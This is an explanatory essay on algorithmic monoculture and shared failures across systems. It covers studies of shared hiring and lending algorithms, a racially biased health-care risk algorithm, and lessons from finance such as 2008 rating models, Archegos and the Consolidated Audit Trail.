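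If two firms use the same algorithm to rank applicants, the firm that hires second gets the second name on the shared list. If it used its own recruiter instead, it would often get that recruiter's first choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two posts, which can either hire the top two names on one ranking or hire one person and make a fresh ranking for the other post. A fresh ranking can correct some of the first one's errors.

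The theorem needs two conditions:

- When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice on either is better on average than the second choice on the same ranking.
- A firm does better when the rival that hires before it is less accurate, because such a rival leaves better candidates behind.

If both conditions hold, then however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose, even though both would do better if neither used it. Each firm gets a slightly better hire by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does, but the rival's use of it worsens the firm's hire by more than the firm's own use improves it. The effect resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower because each driver chooses the route that is quickest for them.

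The losses in the paper's examples are modest. In one with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire fell from 0.552 to 0.551. In another, the firms lost about 4%. Under one standard model of how ranking errors arise, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and if the algorithm is accurate enough, the firms gain from sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the losses in a hiring market of this kind and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. When Kim and colleagues simulated a job market, employers did worse if they all used one language model than if they used different ones. But they did best with each developer's latest model, because the greater accuracy of these models outweighed their greater similarity.

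"Welfare" in the theorem means the total value of the people the firms hire. It leaves out what happens to rejected candidates, so the theorem neither supports nor undermines the translator's complaint. The model also assumes that firms compete for a few people, which fits hiring better than lending.

### Whether sharing shuts more people out

Raghavan, who helped prove the theorem, and Hedden doubt that monoculture increases exclusion. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. They also find that whether a shared algorithm is more likely to shut out an entire social group depends on how biased the available algorithms are assumed to be. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group loses out, while a mixture might give each group a chance. If no algorithm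 is that biased, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could by accident.

Some applicants may benefit when employers share a model. In the job market that Kim and colleagues simulated, each employer could hire one person. When all the employers used the same model, successful applicants tended to get jobs they liked better, because a candidate ranked highly by one firm got offers from many. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of people with time to apply everywhere. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with about seven times as likely when employers chose at random.

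Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect when outcomes depend on a single ranking. An investigator could examine one algorithm instead of working out how dozens interact. This is an advantage for transparency requirements, provided somebody knows the lenders share an algorithm and can get access to it.

Hedden and Raghavan accept one objection to monoculture, that it wastes information. Several different algorithms can correct each other's errors, and a company could in principle combine them into one that does at least as well, though Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical. A single algorithm also tends to favour familiar kinds of people over those it has little data on. In a mixed market, one lender might lend to freelancers despite having little data on them, find that they repay, and win their business. Its rivals could then copy it. If every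 lender uses the same cautious model and it rejects freelancers, none of them learns that freelancers would repay.

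## Whether transparency about each system would reveal a shared failure

Suppose ten lenders serve the translator's area, and each wrongly refuses 10% of the applicants who would have repaid. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse the same good applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten run one model with one cut-off on the same data, they all refuse the same people, so the chance is one in ten. Among a million good applicants who try every lender, the shared model would shut out 100,000, while independent errors would almost certainly shut out nobody.

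A regulator who inspected the lenders one at a time could see the same results in both markets. Each lender would have wrongly refused 100,000 people, and each could have a complete audit trail and an accurate explanation for every refusal. Documentation might show that the lenders had bought the same model. But lenders with different models can also wrongly refuse the same people, and a list of suppliers doesn't show how often that happens.

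### What separate records leave out

Toups and colleagues arrange the outcomes in a grid called a failure matrix, with a row for each person and a column for each system. An audit of one lender covers one column. A person experiences systemic failure when every outcome in their row is a failure, and the total number of failures in each column isn't enough to work out how many people this happens to.

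Comparing lenders in pairs doesn't solve the problem either. In this example, lenders A, B and C each wrongly refuse two of the same four good applicants:

| Applicant | Lenders that refuse her in Northtown | Lenders that refuse her in Southtown |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | A, B and C | A and B |
| Beth | A | A and C |
| Cara | B | B and C |
| Dina | C | None |

In both towns, each lender refuses two people, and any two lenders have exactly one of those people in common. But every lender in Northtown refuses Ana, while everyone in Southtown can borrow from at least one.

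Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. Their separate records show only that the share refused by all ten is between zero and 10%. It would be zero if each lender refused a different tenth of the applicants. To find the true share, someone has to link the lenders' decisions on each applicant and count the good applicants whom all ten refused.

Researchers can also run the same test files through every system, as Toups and colleagues did with commercial products. This method needs no personal records, but it doesn't show how many real people the systems shut out. Toups told Stanford HAI that the team didn't know where companies had deployed the products or who used them.

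The translator's ten refusal letters give her one complete row of the grid. She can't tell from them whether the lenders share a fault or she is a poor risk, and each lender has only its own letter to her. Her credit file may show that she applied elsewhere, but it doesn't normally include what the other lenders decided.

### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani et al., 2026) is the first study to follow real applicants across many employers that screened them with the same vendor's algorithms. The vendor, pymetrics, supplied records of 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

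Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role being filled from random people in the pymetrics database. The model scored every applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. The study counts everyone else as rejected, which is a reasonable simplification because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read them all.

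The models differed but used largely the same data. The company stored each person's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, so one bad session could hurt someone's applications to several employers.

About 534,000 people made more than one application. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten.

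Some people would be rejected everywhere by chance, so the study compares these figures with an independence baseline, which multiplies the rejection rates of the positions each person applied for. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. At that rate, independent models would reject about 3% of people who applied for four positions from all four, and about 0.02% of people who applied for ten from all ten. These figures are rough because they use the average rate, while the study used the actual rate for each position. The study found more people rejected everywhere than its baseline predicted, however many applications they had made.

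The 4% figure for ten applications calls for some caution because it represents only about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions. People also tend to stop applying once they have a job, so those who make a tenth application are more likely than others to have been rejected before. This would raise the rate of systemic rejection even if the employers had nothing in common.

The baseline also makes no allowance for candidates who are weak everywhere. Toups and colleagues, who used the same kind of baseline, defend this choice by noting that a case can be hard for one type of model and easy for another, or for a person. Any allowance for difficulty would therefore depend on which model or person the researchers had in mind.

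### How 108 other employers compared

Bommasani and colleagues checked the baseline by applying it to an earlier experiment, in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious job applications to 108 large American companies. Some of these companies probably used screening algorithms, but not all from the same vendor.

The baseline predicted the results well. Of the invented applicants who applied to two companies, 58.2% heard from neither, compared with the predicted 57.7%. Of those who applied to 15, 1.9% heard from none, compared with the predicted 1.6%. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess they found at pymetrics may therefore be a feature of centralised screening rather than of hiring in general.

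This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline's team designed the invented applicants' CVs to be equally appealing. Real applicants vary, and a poorly qualified one could expect rejection from many unconnected employers. The experiment confirms that the baseline works when candidates are alike, but it doesn't show that real candidates would get independent results from separate recruiters.

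### Applying to jobs that people never applied for

A simulation avoided one of these problems. The models always give the same score for the same game results, so the researchers could find out what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They picked 1,000 applicants at random, and pymetrics scored 939 of them with 495 models. None failed every model, and even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models, or about 11%.

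Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers then limited each person to models they might plausibly face. A model counted as plausible if another applicant had faced both it and a model this person had actually faced. That gave an average of 145 models per person, from which the researchers drew random sets. Each set had to include 25 models before fewer than 0.1% of people failed every model in their set. If the models had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

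In the simulation, the researchers set how many applications each person made, so the excess can't be due to successful people dropping out. The simulation also shows how someone can fail everywhere they apply even though dozens of models would accept them, because they can't know which models those are. A person whom only 11% of models recommend has about a one in three chance of being rejected by all ten models picked at random, and a 6% chance of being rejected by all 25. But the simulation doesn't show whether such people are weak candidates or good ones whose ability the games fail to measure.

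The study found 42 models that more than one employer used, linking 142 pairs of employers. Anyone who applied to both employers in a pair through their shared model got the same score twice, although they could reasonably have expected two separate assessments. Very few people did this, so most of the excess must have come from models that were similar but not identical, and a regulator who looked only for shared models would have missed it.

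### How pooling hid a racial disparity

The study also found a problem that combining data can hide. Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, an impact ratio should be at least 0.8. Across all its positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, which gives a passing ratio of 0.90. The ratios for Asian and Hispanic applicants also passed, and the company's own researchers had earlier reached the same conclusion.

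But the American guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) had a ratio below 0.8 that was unlikely to be due to chance. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for them at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more applications would have succeeded at this stage. A smaller share of positions had the same problem for Asian applicants (5.3%), but more people were affected because more Asian people had applied.

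An invented example shows how an average can hide this. Job A is easy to get and Job B is hard, and more of the Black applicants apply for Job A:

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 540 of 900 (60%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Job B | 14 of 100 (14%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs | 554 of 1,000 (55.4%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.11 |

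Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, yet Black applicants appear to have an advantage in the combined figures. An audit that pools results from many employers, as New York City allows for hiring tools, could be misleading in the same way.

When each employer's results are kept separate, investigators cannot see what happens to one person across employers. Adding the results together can hide what happens at a single position, so combined data are useful only if investigators can still trace each result to a person and a position.

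The true number of positions with a disparity may be higher than 82. Only 40% of applicants stated their race, partly because employers could decide whether pymetrics asked, and many positions had too few answers to test.

### Why the researchers could see this

No employer could have done this study with its own records. The vendor could track people across employers because it gave each applicant a single identifier and reused their game results. American employers with at least 100 staff report the make-up of their workforce to a federal agency every year, but these reports contain only totals, so nobody can use them to follow a rejected applicant from one company to the next.

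The research also depended on the vendor's consent. Under the access agreement, pymetrics could remove confidential business information from the paper during a 30-day review but could not block the findings. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice. The researchers had access until the end of 2025 and then had to delete the data, so anyone checking the results would need a new agreement. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from volunteering.

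The study is about screening by games, and tools that read CVs may behave differently. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted success at work, and they didn't know whom the employers finally hired. They therefore found systemic rejection but could not say how much of it was systemic failure. The racial disparities don't depend on a measure of quality in the same way. Under American law they can justify an investigation, although an employer may still be able to defend its test as necessary for the job.

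### A fault that one hospital's data exposed

Using the same system everywhere can also make a fault easier to find. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 2% chance of discovering a serious fault in their software in a given year. If they all use one product, the chance that at least one of them finds the fault is 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and a single discovery can help everyone. If each uses a different product with a different fault, they can expect to find only two of the 100 faults that year.

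Something close to this happened with an American algorithm that predicts which patients will need the most care. Health systems used it to choose patients for programmes with extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital.

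At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm, which didn't use race, predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had more difficulty getting care. The algorithm therefore rated them as healthier than they were. If equally sick patients had had an equal chance of qualifying automatically, the Black share of those who qualified that way would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

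The usual checks would not have found this fault. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, and cost was also the measure the Society of Actuaries had used to compare the ten most widely used products of this kind. A hundred hospitals relying on that measure would all have missed the problem, so the 87% in the example applies only if they check in different ways. An explanation of one patient's score would not have mentioned race either.

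Doctors, who could enrol other patients with fairly high scores, corrected only a little of the bias. Of the people who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

The researchers found the cause because they knew the algorithm's inputs, its scores and what it was designed to predict, and had medical records to compare with the scores. Users of commercial algorithms seldom get all of this. The records covered patients the algorithm had not selected as well as those it had, whereas a lender has no comparable records for the people it refuses.

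### What happened after the discovery

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the result. At the same risk scores, the Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried predicting a mixture of health and cost instead of cost alone. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions, without changing the rest of the model. They planned to include such improvements in a later version.

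The manufacturer, UnitedHealth Group's Optum, was more defensive in public and called the study's conclusions "misleading" (Morse, *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*). According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, UnitedHealth said when the study came out that the model was highly predictive of cost and was only one of many things meant to guide the choice of patients. In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth and told it to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study. An industry analyst objected that the study had examined only one medical centre, so the fault might lie in how that centre used the tool. The national data largely resolve this objection for the scores themselves, but they don't show how other hospitals used the scores.

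In December 2019, Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden asked federal agencies what they were doing about biased health algorithms. They also wrote to company executives for details of the algorithms in use (Senator Wyden's office, *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*). Optum was then still working on a fix (Nextgov, *Senators Want to Know How FTC, CMS Will Prevent Bias*, 2019).

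The discovery helped less with rival products. A year after the study, the journalist Casey Ross, reporting for the health news site STAT, found at least half a dozen other common products that predicted costs in a similar way (Ross, 2020, *How software infuses racism into U.S. health care*). No two had exactly the same design, and none of the developers of the most widely used ones warned customers about racial disparities.

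Rivals could at least copy the test, as Milliman (2020) did when it used the study's definition of bias to check the risk models it sells. The test may not need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that can identify, from a sample of 1,024 patients, which outcome a model should predict to minimise this kind of bias. But each rival would have to choose to run such a test, whereas Optum could in principle correct its own product for all its customers at once.

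The case therefore supports Hedden and Raghavan's point that a single algorithm is easier to investigate. But for the fault to be fixed, it has to show up in one user's data, somebody there needs enough access to recognise it, and the provider has to act. Until then, the fault affects everyone who uses the product. The hospital's data came from 2013 to 2015, but the study did not appear until 2019.

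### Three kinds of shared failure

How much transparency can reveal depends on where the evidence of a shared failure is, and for some failures there is no evidence yet:

| Where the failure is visible | Example | What could reveal it | What would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one system | An algorithm predicts cost instead of illness | Documentation of what the model predicts, and an audit against real outcomes | Explanations of single decisions |
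| Only across systems | Different hiring models reject the same person | Outcomes linked by person, or identical test files run through every system | Any number of separate audits |
| Only once conditions change | Every lender's model learned from years of low unemployment | Joint stress tests, and a record of who depends on which supplier | Past outcomes, even linked ones |

Most current transparency requirements work best for faults visible within one system. If the health algorithm's documentation had stated that it predicted spending, an alert hospital could have asked whether spending was a fair measure of need. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said he hoped developers would run basic audits before using a product on patients. Once someone finds a fault, a list of the product's other users makes it possible to warn them.

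More detail about each system doesn't help much when a failure is visible only across systems. A model identifier in every audit trail would have exposed the 42 shared hiring models without revealing anything about the applicants, but it would not have shown how often different models rejected the same people. Measuring that overlap requires either personal records from many organisations, which carries privacy risks, or a set of test files that every provider agrees to run.

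The translator's case falls partly into both categories. The penalty for irregular deposits is a bad rule inside each model, and a single lender could discover this by approving some freelancers and seeing whether they repay. But the lender could not learn from this experiment that the translator had nowhere else to borrow.

Failures that appear only once conditions change are the hardest to detect in advance. For example, ten lenders' models might all treat a fall in income as temporary because it usually was in the years covered by their training data. While jobs are plentiful, each model would make its own scattered mistakes, and even perfect linked records could show a joint failure rate close to the independence baseline. In a recession, all ten would misjudge the same borrowers, and the earlier records would have falsely reassured regulators.

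A stress test could expose some of these weaknesses. Each lender could cut the incomes in a set of test files by a fifth, run its model and report which applicants it would approve. The lenders would have to use the same files to see whether their mistakes coincided. To identify those mistakes, someone would also have to know the right decisions for a recession that hadn't happened, and the test could cover only the changes its designers thought of.

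Some dependencies are easier to identify because the regulator needs only a list of suppliers. More than 60 of the 100 largest American companies used the hiring vendor HireVue in May 2023, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that a long outage there could delay hiring at thousands of employers. A regulator could see this risk without reviewing any job applications. In the example of the forty lenders that share a model, the first lender to notice a problem with Monday's faulty update would know from such a list which 39 others to call.

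## What market-wide records did in finance

After the 2008 crisis and a stock market crash in 2010, financial regulators began collecting records from many firms in one place, which the translator's case also seems to need. But a lack of records was not always the main problem, since the most dangerous assumption in 2008 was available for anyone to read.

### The rating models of 2008

Before the crisis, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into pools and sold investors claims on the borrowers' payments. Junior investors took the first losses, and senior investors lost money only if a large share of the borrowers defaulted. Banks then bundled the riskier claims from many pools into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and divided those into junior and senior claims too. The safety of a senior claim depended heavily on whether many borrowers would default at the same time.

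Three agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, rated most of these securities, and by the mid-2000s they used closely related models for CDOs. The best-known technique was the Gaussian copula, which David Li applied to credit in 2000. In its simplest form, it gives each loan *i* a hidden score:

X(*i*) = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z(*i*)

M is a random number for the state of the economy, which affects every borrower, and Z(*i*) is a random number for borrower *i*'s own luck. The correlation ρ sets how much the economy affects the score. A borrower defaults if their score falls below a cut-off, which the modeller chooses to match the average default rate.

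Suppose each loan in a very large pool has a 5% chance of default, and senior investors lose money only if more than 20% of the loans default. Let ρ measure how closely the loans' risks are linked. In an economy so bad that only one in a hundred would be worse, about 12% of the loans default if ρ is 0.05, and the senior investors are safe. They lose money if ρ is 0.30, because about 33% of the loans default. The average default rate is 5% in both cases, so checking that rate alone would not show which value of ρ was right.

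The rating agencies published their methods and gave bankers software that ran the models. In an early account of its approach, Moody's acknowledged that it had too few defaults to measure the correlation between them directly. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American investigation, Moody's relied instead on data from about 20 years in which house prices had generally risen. The shared failure appeared only when prices fell across the country. Borrowers defaulted together, and the agencies eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006.

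Disclosure did not prevent the losses, partly because few buyers had a reason to question a rating. Bank rules required less capital for highly rated securities, and many funds could buy nothing else, so the rating was valuable to them whether or not it was right. The banks that issued the securities also paid the agencies. Bankers could use the agencies' own software to adjust a planned CDO until it just earned the desired rating, so publishing the model helped them exploit its weaknesses. A second agency's opinion gave little protection, because it relied on similar assumptions.

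Clayton Holdings, which checked samples of mortgages for banks, found that 28% of the loans it reviewed in 2006 and early 2007 failed to meet the required standards. The banks accepted 39% of those loans anyway, and the Commission found that they did not tell investors.

A few hedge fund managers, such as Michael Burry, read the documents and recognised the danger. They could profit by betting against the securities, but they had no authority over the agencies or the banks. Banks used some of these bets to build new CDOs, which could be made from contracts that paid out when mortgage securities failed.

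### Swap reporting and the collapse of Archegos

Regulators also lacked a record of who would bear the losses. The insurer AIG had sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay the buyer if a security fails, on large amounts of mortgage debt. Each buyer knew about its own contracts, but regulators had no central record of AIG's total. In September 2008 the US central bank lent AIG $85 billion to keep it from collapsing. A year later, G20 leaders agreed that firms should report all derivatives contracts, which include swaps, to central databases called trade repositories.

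The first American reports were hard to use. In 2012 JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on credit swaps built up by a trader nicknamed the London Whale. The following March, Scott O'Malia, a commissioner at the CFTC, the derivatives regulator, said its staff could not find the Whale in their data files. Firms had reported the same kinds of information in different formats, so the regulator could not read the records together.

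Archegos, Bill Hwang's private investment firm, exposed a different gap in March 2021. It used total return swaps, in which a bank typically buys shares and passes the gains and losses to its client. The client pays a fee and puts up a deposit called margin. By then Archegos had about $36 billion of its own money and $160 billion of exposure, concentrated in a few companies and divided among several banks.

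Each bank could see its own swaps with Archegos but not the total across all banks. Suppose six banks each hold $5 billion of one company's shares for the same client, and the market can absorb sales of $500 million a day without a sharp fall in price. Each bank expects that if the client defaults, it can sell its shares in ten days. But all six would be selling to the same buyers, and together they would need 60 days.

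When several of its shares fell, Archegos could not pay the extra margin the banks demanded. The banks lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. Several reporting rules existed at the time, but none gave American regulators the full picture:

| Reporting rule | In force in March 2021? | Did it cover the Archegos swaps? |
|---|---|---|
| US quarterly reports of large investors' shareholdings | Yes | No. The banks reported the shares they had bought as their own |
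| US disclosure of stakes above 5% in a company | Yes | Generally not, because the swaps paid cash and carried no votes |
| CFTC swap reporting | Yes, since 2012–13 | No. Swaps on single shares belonged to another regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| SEC reporting of swaps on single shares | No. It began on 8 November 2021 | It would have |
| EU and UK derivatives reporting | Yes, since 2014 | Partly, where a bank had booked the swap in Europe |

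The SEC's rule took effect more than eleven years after Congress ordered it. European regulators had already received some of the evidence. In 2022, ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, showed that regulators could use the European reports to monitor concentrated borrowing like that at Archegos. No supervisor is known to have acted on those reports before the firm collapsed.

Credit Suisse might not have needed better records. The law firm Paul, Weiss, which investigated for the bank's board, found that Archegos had repeatedly exceeded the bank's risk limits while putting up average margin of only about 7.5% on its swaps. Staff had discussed the problem for months without resolving it. Other banks had less warning because Archegos employees had lied to lenders about the firm's positions elsewhere. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024. A regulator with linked records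 could have checked what Archegos told lenders, which no bank could do alone.

The SEC proposed in December 2021 to make very large swap positions public, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Regulators receive more information than they did before Archegos, but competing banks still depend largely on what a client tells them.

### Eighteen minutes that took months to explain

In the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, known as the Flash Crash, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by more than 1,000 points and recovered within the hour, according to WatersTechnology's *The Consolidated Audit Trail faces an uncertain fate*. Although the crash was visible to everyone as it happened, nobody could immediately say what had caused it.

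A joint report by the SEC and the CFTC, published almost five months after the flash crash of May 6, 2010, traced its start to an investment firm selling 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The firm's software was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and rapidly traded them among themselves, which raised the volume and made the software sell faster. As other traders withdrew, some shares briefly traded for a cent.

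The advocacy group Better Markets (2021) says the SEC needed months and thousands of staff hours to reconstruct less than 18 minutes of trading. POLITICO Pro's *SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail* says that many exchanges and brokers supplied data in different formats and only on request, and that it regularly took weeks to assemble. Even then, the joint report did not mention Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his home near London. In 2015 American authorities charged him with placing large fake orders that day and said the orders had contributed to the crash.

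In June 2010 the SEC approved automatic trading pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far. Regulators could take this useful precaution before they understood the cause because a pause doesn't depend on knowing which trader started a fall.

### Building the Consolidated Audit Trail

In 2012, the SEC ordered exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to avoid another reconstruction of this kind. It covers orders for shares and listed options across the American market, including orders that traders change or cancel.

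Suppose an investor asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares. The broker sends the order to one exchange, which fills half of it. The broker then cancels the rest and sends a new order elsewhere. Each firm reports its own steps with an order identifier. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the central system uses these identifiers to join the steps in a "daisy chain" and gives the chain a single code. Another code connects one customer's orders across brokers. The translator's refusals lack both links.

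The CAT does not cover futures, where the Flash Crash began. It was also not designed to stop a crash in progress, since the original rules gave firms until the next morning to report each day's orders.

Building it took much longer than the regulators had planned. The SEC approved a detailed plan in 2016, brokers began reporting in 2020, and the exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024, 14 years after the crash. The costs grew too:

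| | Expected in 2016 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Records a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |
| Annual operating cost | $55.8 million | $248 million in the first 2025 budget; $156 million in the 2026 budget |

The cost per record was lower than planned. Dividing the 2025 budget by the number of records in 2024 gives about $1.60 per million records, compared with $3.80 in the original estimates. The total cost rose because trading produced more than ten times as many records as expected. These figures exclude what brokers spend preparing their own reports.

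The CAT has given investigators information they could not easily get before. The SEC says its older system for requesting data from brokers covers only completed trades. That system therefore can't reveal spoofing, in which a trader places orders to mislead others and cancels them before anyone accepts. The CAT records those cancellations. SEC staff also used it to study the surge in GameStop shares in January 2021, when the number of accounts trading the stock in a day rose from under 10,000 to almost 900,000. They found that short sellers, who had bet on a fall and were buying shares to close their bets, accounted for only a small part of the buying.

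The SEC has also used the data to design new market rules, a practice the industry group SIFMA criticised in *Government in the Dark*. All these uses help regulators explain or punish conduct, or revise rules later. They do not show that the CAT has prevented a crash, which would be hard to establish.

### The CAT's position in 2026

Privacy was a major objection from the start. The original plan included names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers, but the SEC removed them in stages between 2020 and January 2026. Regulators can still follow a customer's code across brokers, but must ask a broker for the customer's identity. Some critics still consider this too much surveillance. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce defended people's right to "participate in the market unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and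 Trade Data Collection*.

A-Team Insight's *SEC Approves Cost-Saving Measures for the Consolidated Audit Trail* reports that the SEC has also allowed the CAT to delete data more than three years old. American authorities charged Sarao almost five years after the Flash Crash, so a similar rule for futures records could have allowed the evidence to be deleted before then.

In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the way the CAT was funded. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), the court found that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share of the cost to brokers, and had left actual costs out of its economic analysis. In March 2026 the SEC approved a replacement that lets the CAT charge brokers only until the end of March 2028. Opponents have challenged this arrangement too, and a separate lawsuit in Texas disputes the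 SEC's power to require the CAT at all.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) and fund it with money from Congress (Randall (2026), *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Exchanges and brokers would continue to report much the same data. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and Nasdaq, Cboe and Citadel are among the firms that had supported public funding (Legis1 (2026), *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*). The SEC's chair had estimated in August that a transition would probably last until late 2027 (Atkins (2026), *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). Public funding would end the dispute over who pays the fees, but a future Congress could weaken the CAT by cutting its budget.

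### What supervisors can see of correlated AI use

Trading records show that many firms sold at once, but not whether their AI systems sold for the same reason. EU rules come closer than most to showing this, because since 2018 investment firms there have had to report to regulators which algorithm was responsible for a trade. But each firm chooses its own code for the algorithm, so two firms that use the same supplier's model can report it under unrelated codes.

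The Bank of England's committee on financial stability examined the problem in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025). A passage quoted by the blogger elmerdata in *Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) warns that AI-based traders could "take increasingly correlated positions" because they use a small number of models or datasets, or because separate designs converge. MLex's *AI faces closer scrutiny from Bank of England* (2025) reports that the committee acknowledged a "high degree of uncertainty" about AI's effects and planned to expand its monitoring.

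Much of what the Bank of England knows about firms' use of AI comes from asking them. In a 2024 survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of firms said they already used AI. When firms named their model suppliers, three companies accounted for 44% of the answers. These figures measure concentration among suppliers, but not how different models would react to the same news. Firms may not know this themselves, since 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used.

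A parliamentary committee later accused the Bank of waiting to see what would happen. The Bank disagreed, and in April 2026 it described scenario analysis and simulations that would examine herding, in which many traders make the same move at once (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)). Researchers can use simulations to study failures that have left no records yet, as Ross and colleagues did with AI traders, but the results depend on how closely the simulated models resemble the ones firms use.

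A December 2025 report by scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks across the EU's financial system, lists similar models among the features of AI that could increase systemic risk. It also lists the difficulty users and authorities have in monitoring complex systems. According to the ESRB's *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025), the advisers recommend a measured response, including possible changes to the rules that keep financial firms safe. Firms could then hold larger reserves against the shared errors that better monitoring still missed.

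According to elmerdata, the June 2026 annual report of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, called for supervisors to see enough to identify correlated exposures that models create, as well as herding and possible collusion between algorithms. Finance has some of the most extensive records of any industry, yet its supervisors still can't routinely measure how alike firms' AI systems are.

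### What trades have that loan refusals do not

A share has the same identity at every exchange, so a regulator can match reports about it from firms that have never dealt with each other. Each lender, by contrast, gives the translator a different application number and may describe the same weakness in different words.

Trades also have prices, which reveal many mistakes quickly. When a share in a large company sold for a cent, investors could see within minutes that the price was wrong. Nothing similar reveals a mistaken loan refusal, so linked records could show that every lender had refused the translator, but not that the refusals were wrong.

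The SEC could order the CAT because it already supervised the exchanges and brokers that held the data. Even so, the CAT took 12 years to put in place after the SEC adopted the rule. No single regulator has similar authority over all the employers that use hiring software, or over every lender, landlord and hospital that uses AI.

American mortgage lending shows that regulators can collect records of decisions about people. Since 1990 most lenders have had to report individual applications, including refusals, with details such as the applicant's race and income. Since 2018 the reports have also identified the automated underwriting system, if the lender used one. A researcher can therefore compare refusal rates across lenders that use the same system. But the reports have no code that identifies the same applicant at different lenders, so researchers can't use them alone to count the people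 whom every lender refused.

A customer code like the CAT's would fill that gap without putting names in the central database. The database would still record every time a person applied for credit and failed to get it, which many people would consider more sensitive than their share trades. Data volume would be a smaller problem, since even a very large lending market produces far fewer applications than the stock market produces orders.

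## Rules designed to find and stop shared failures

A database that followed every applicant from lender to lender would be the most intrusive way to look for shared failures. Other rules could find some of them with less personal data, and a few already exist in finance. Each has a blind spot:

| Rule | Who sends what to whom | What it would reveal | What it would miss | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
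| Supplier register | Firms send lists of their contracts to a regulator | Whom one outage or bad update would affect | Unrelated models that make the same errors | Yes, in EU finance |
| Component list | Providers give buyers or a regulator a list of base models and data sources | Hidden links between suppliers | Models that converge without sharing parts | Partly |
| Incident reports | Providers or deployers report to an authority | Faults that somebody has recognised | Faults that look like normal decisions | Yes, in EU finance; the AI Act's version has probably not taken effect |
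| Linked outcomes | Deployers send coded decisions to a regulator | People whom everyone refuses | Whether the refusals were wrong | Not across lenders or employers in general |
| Joint tests | Providers run common files and send the results to a regulator | Errors that systems share on those files | Situations that the files leave out | There is a precedent in EU bank supervision |
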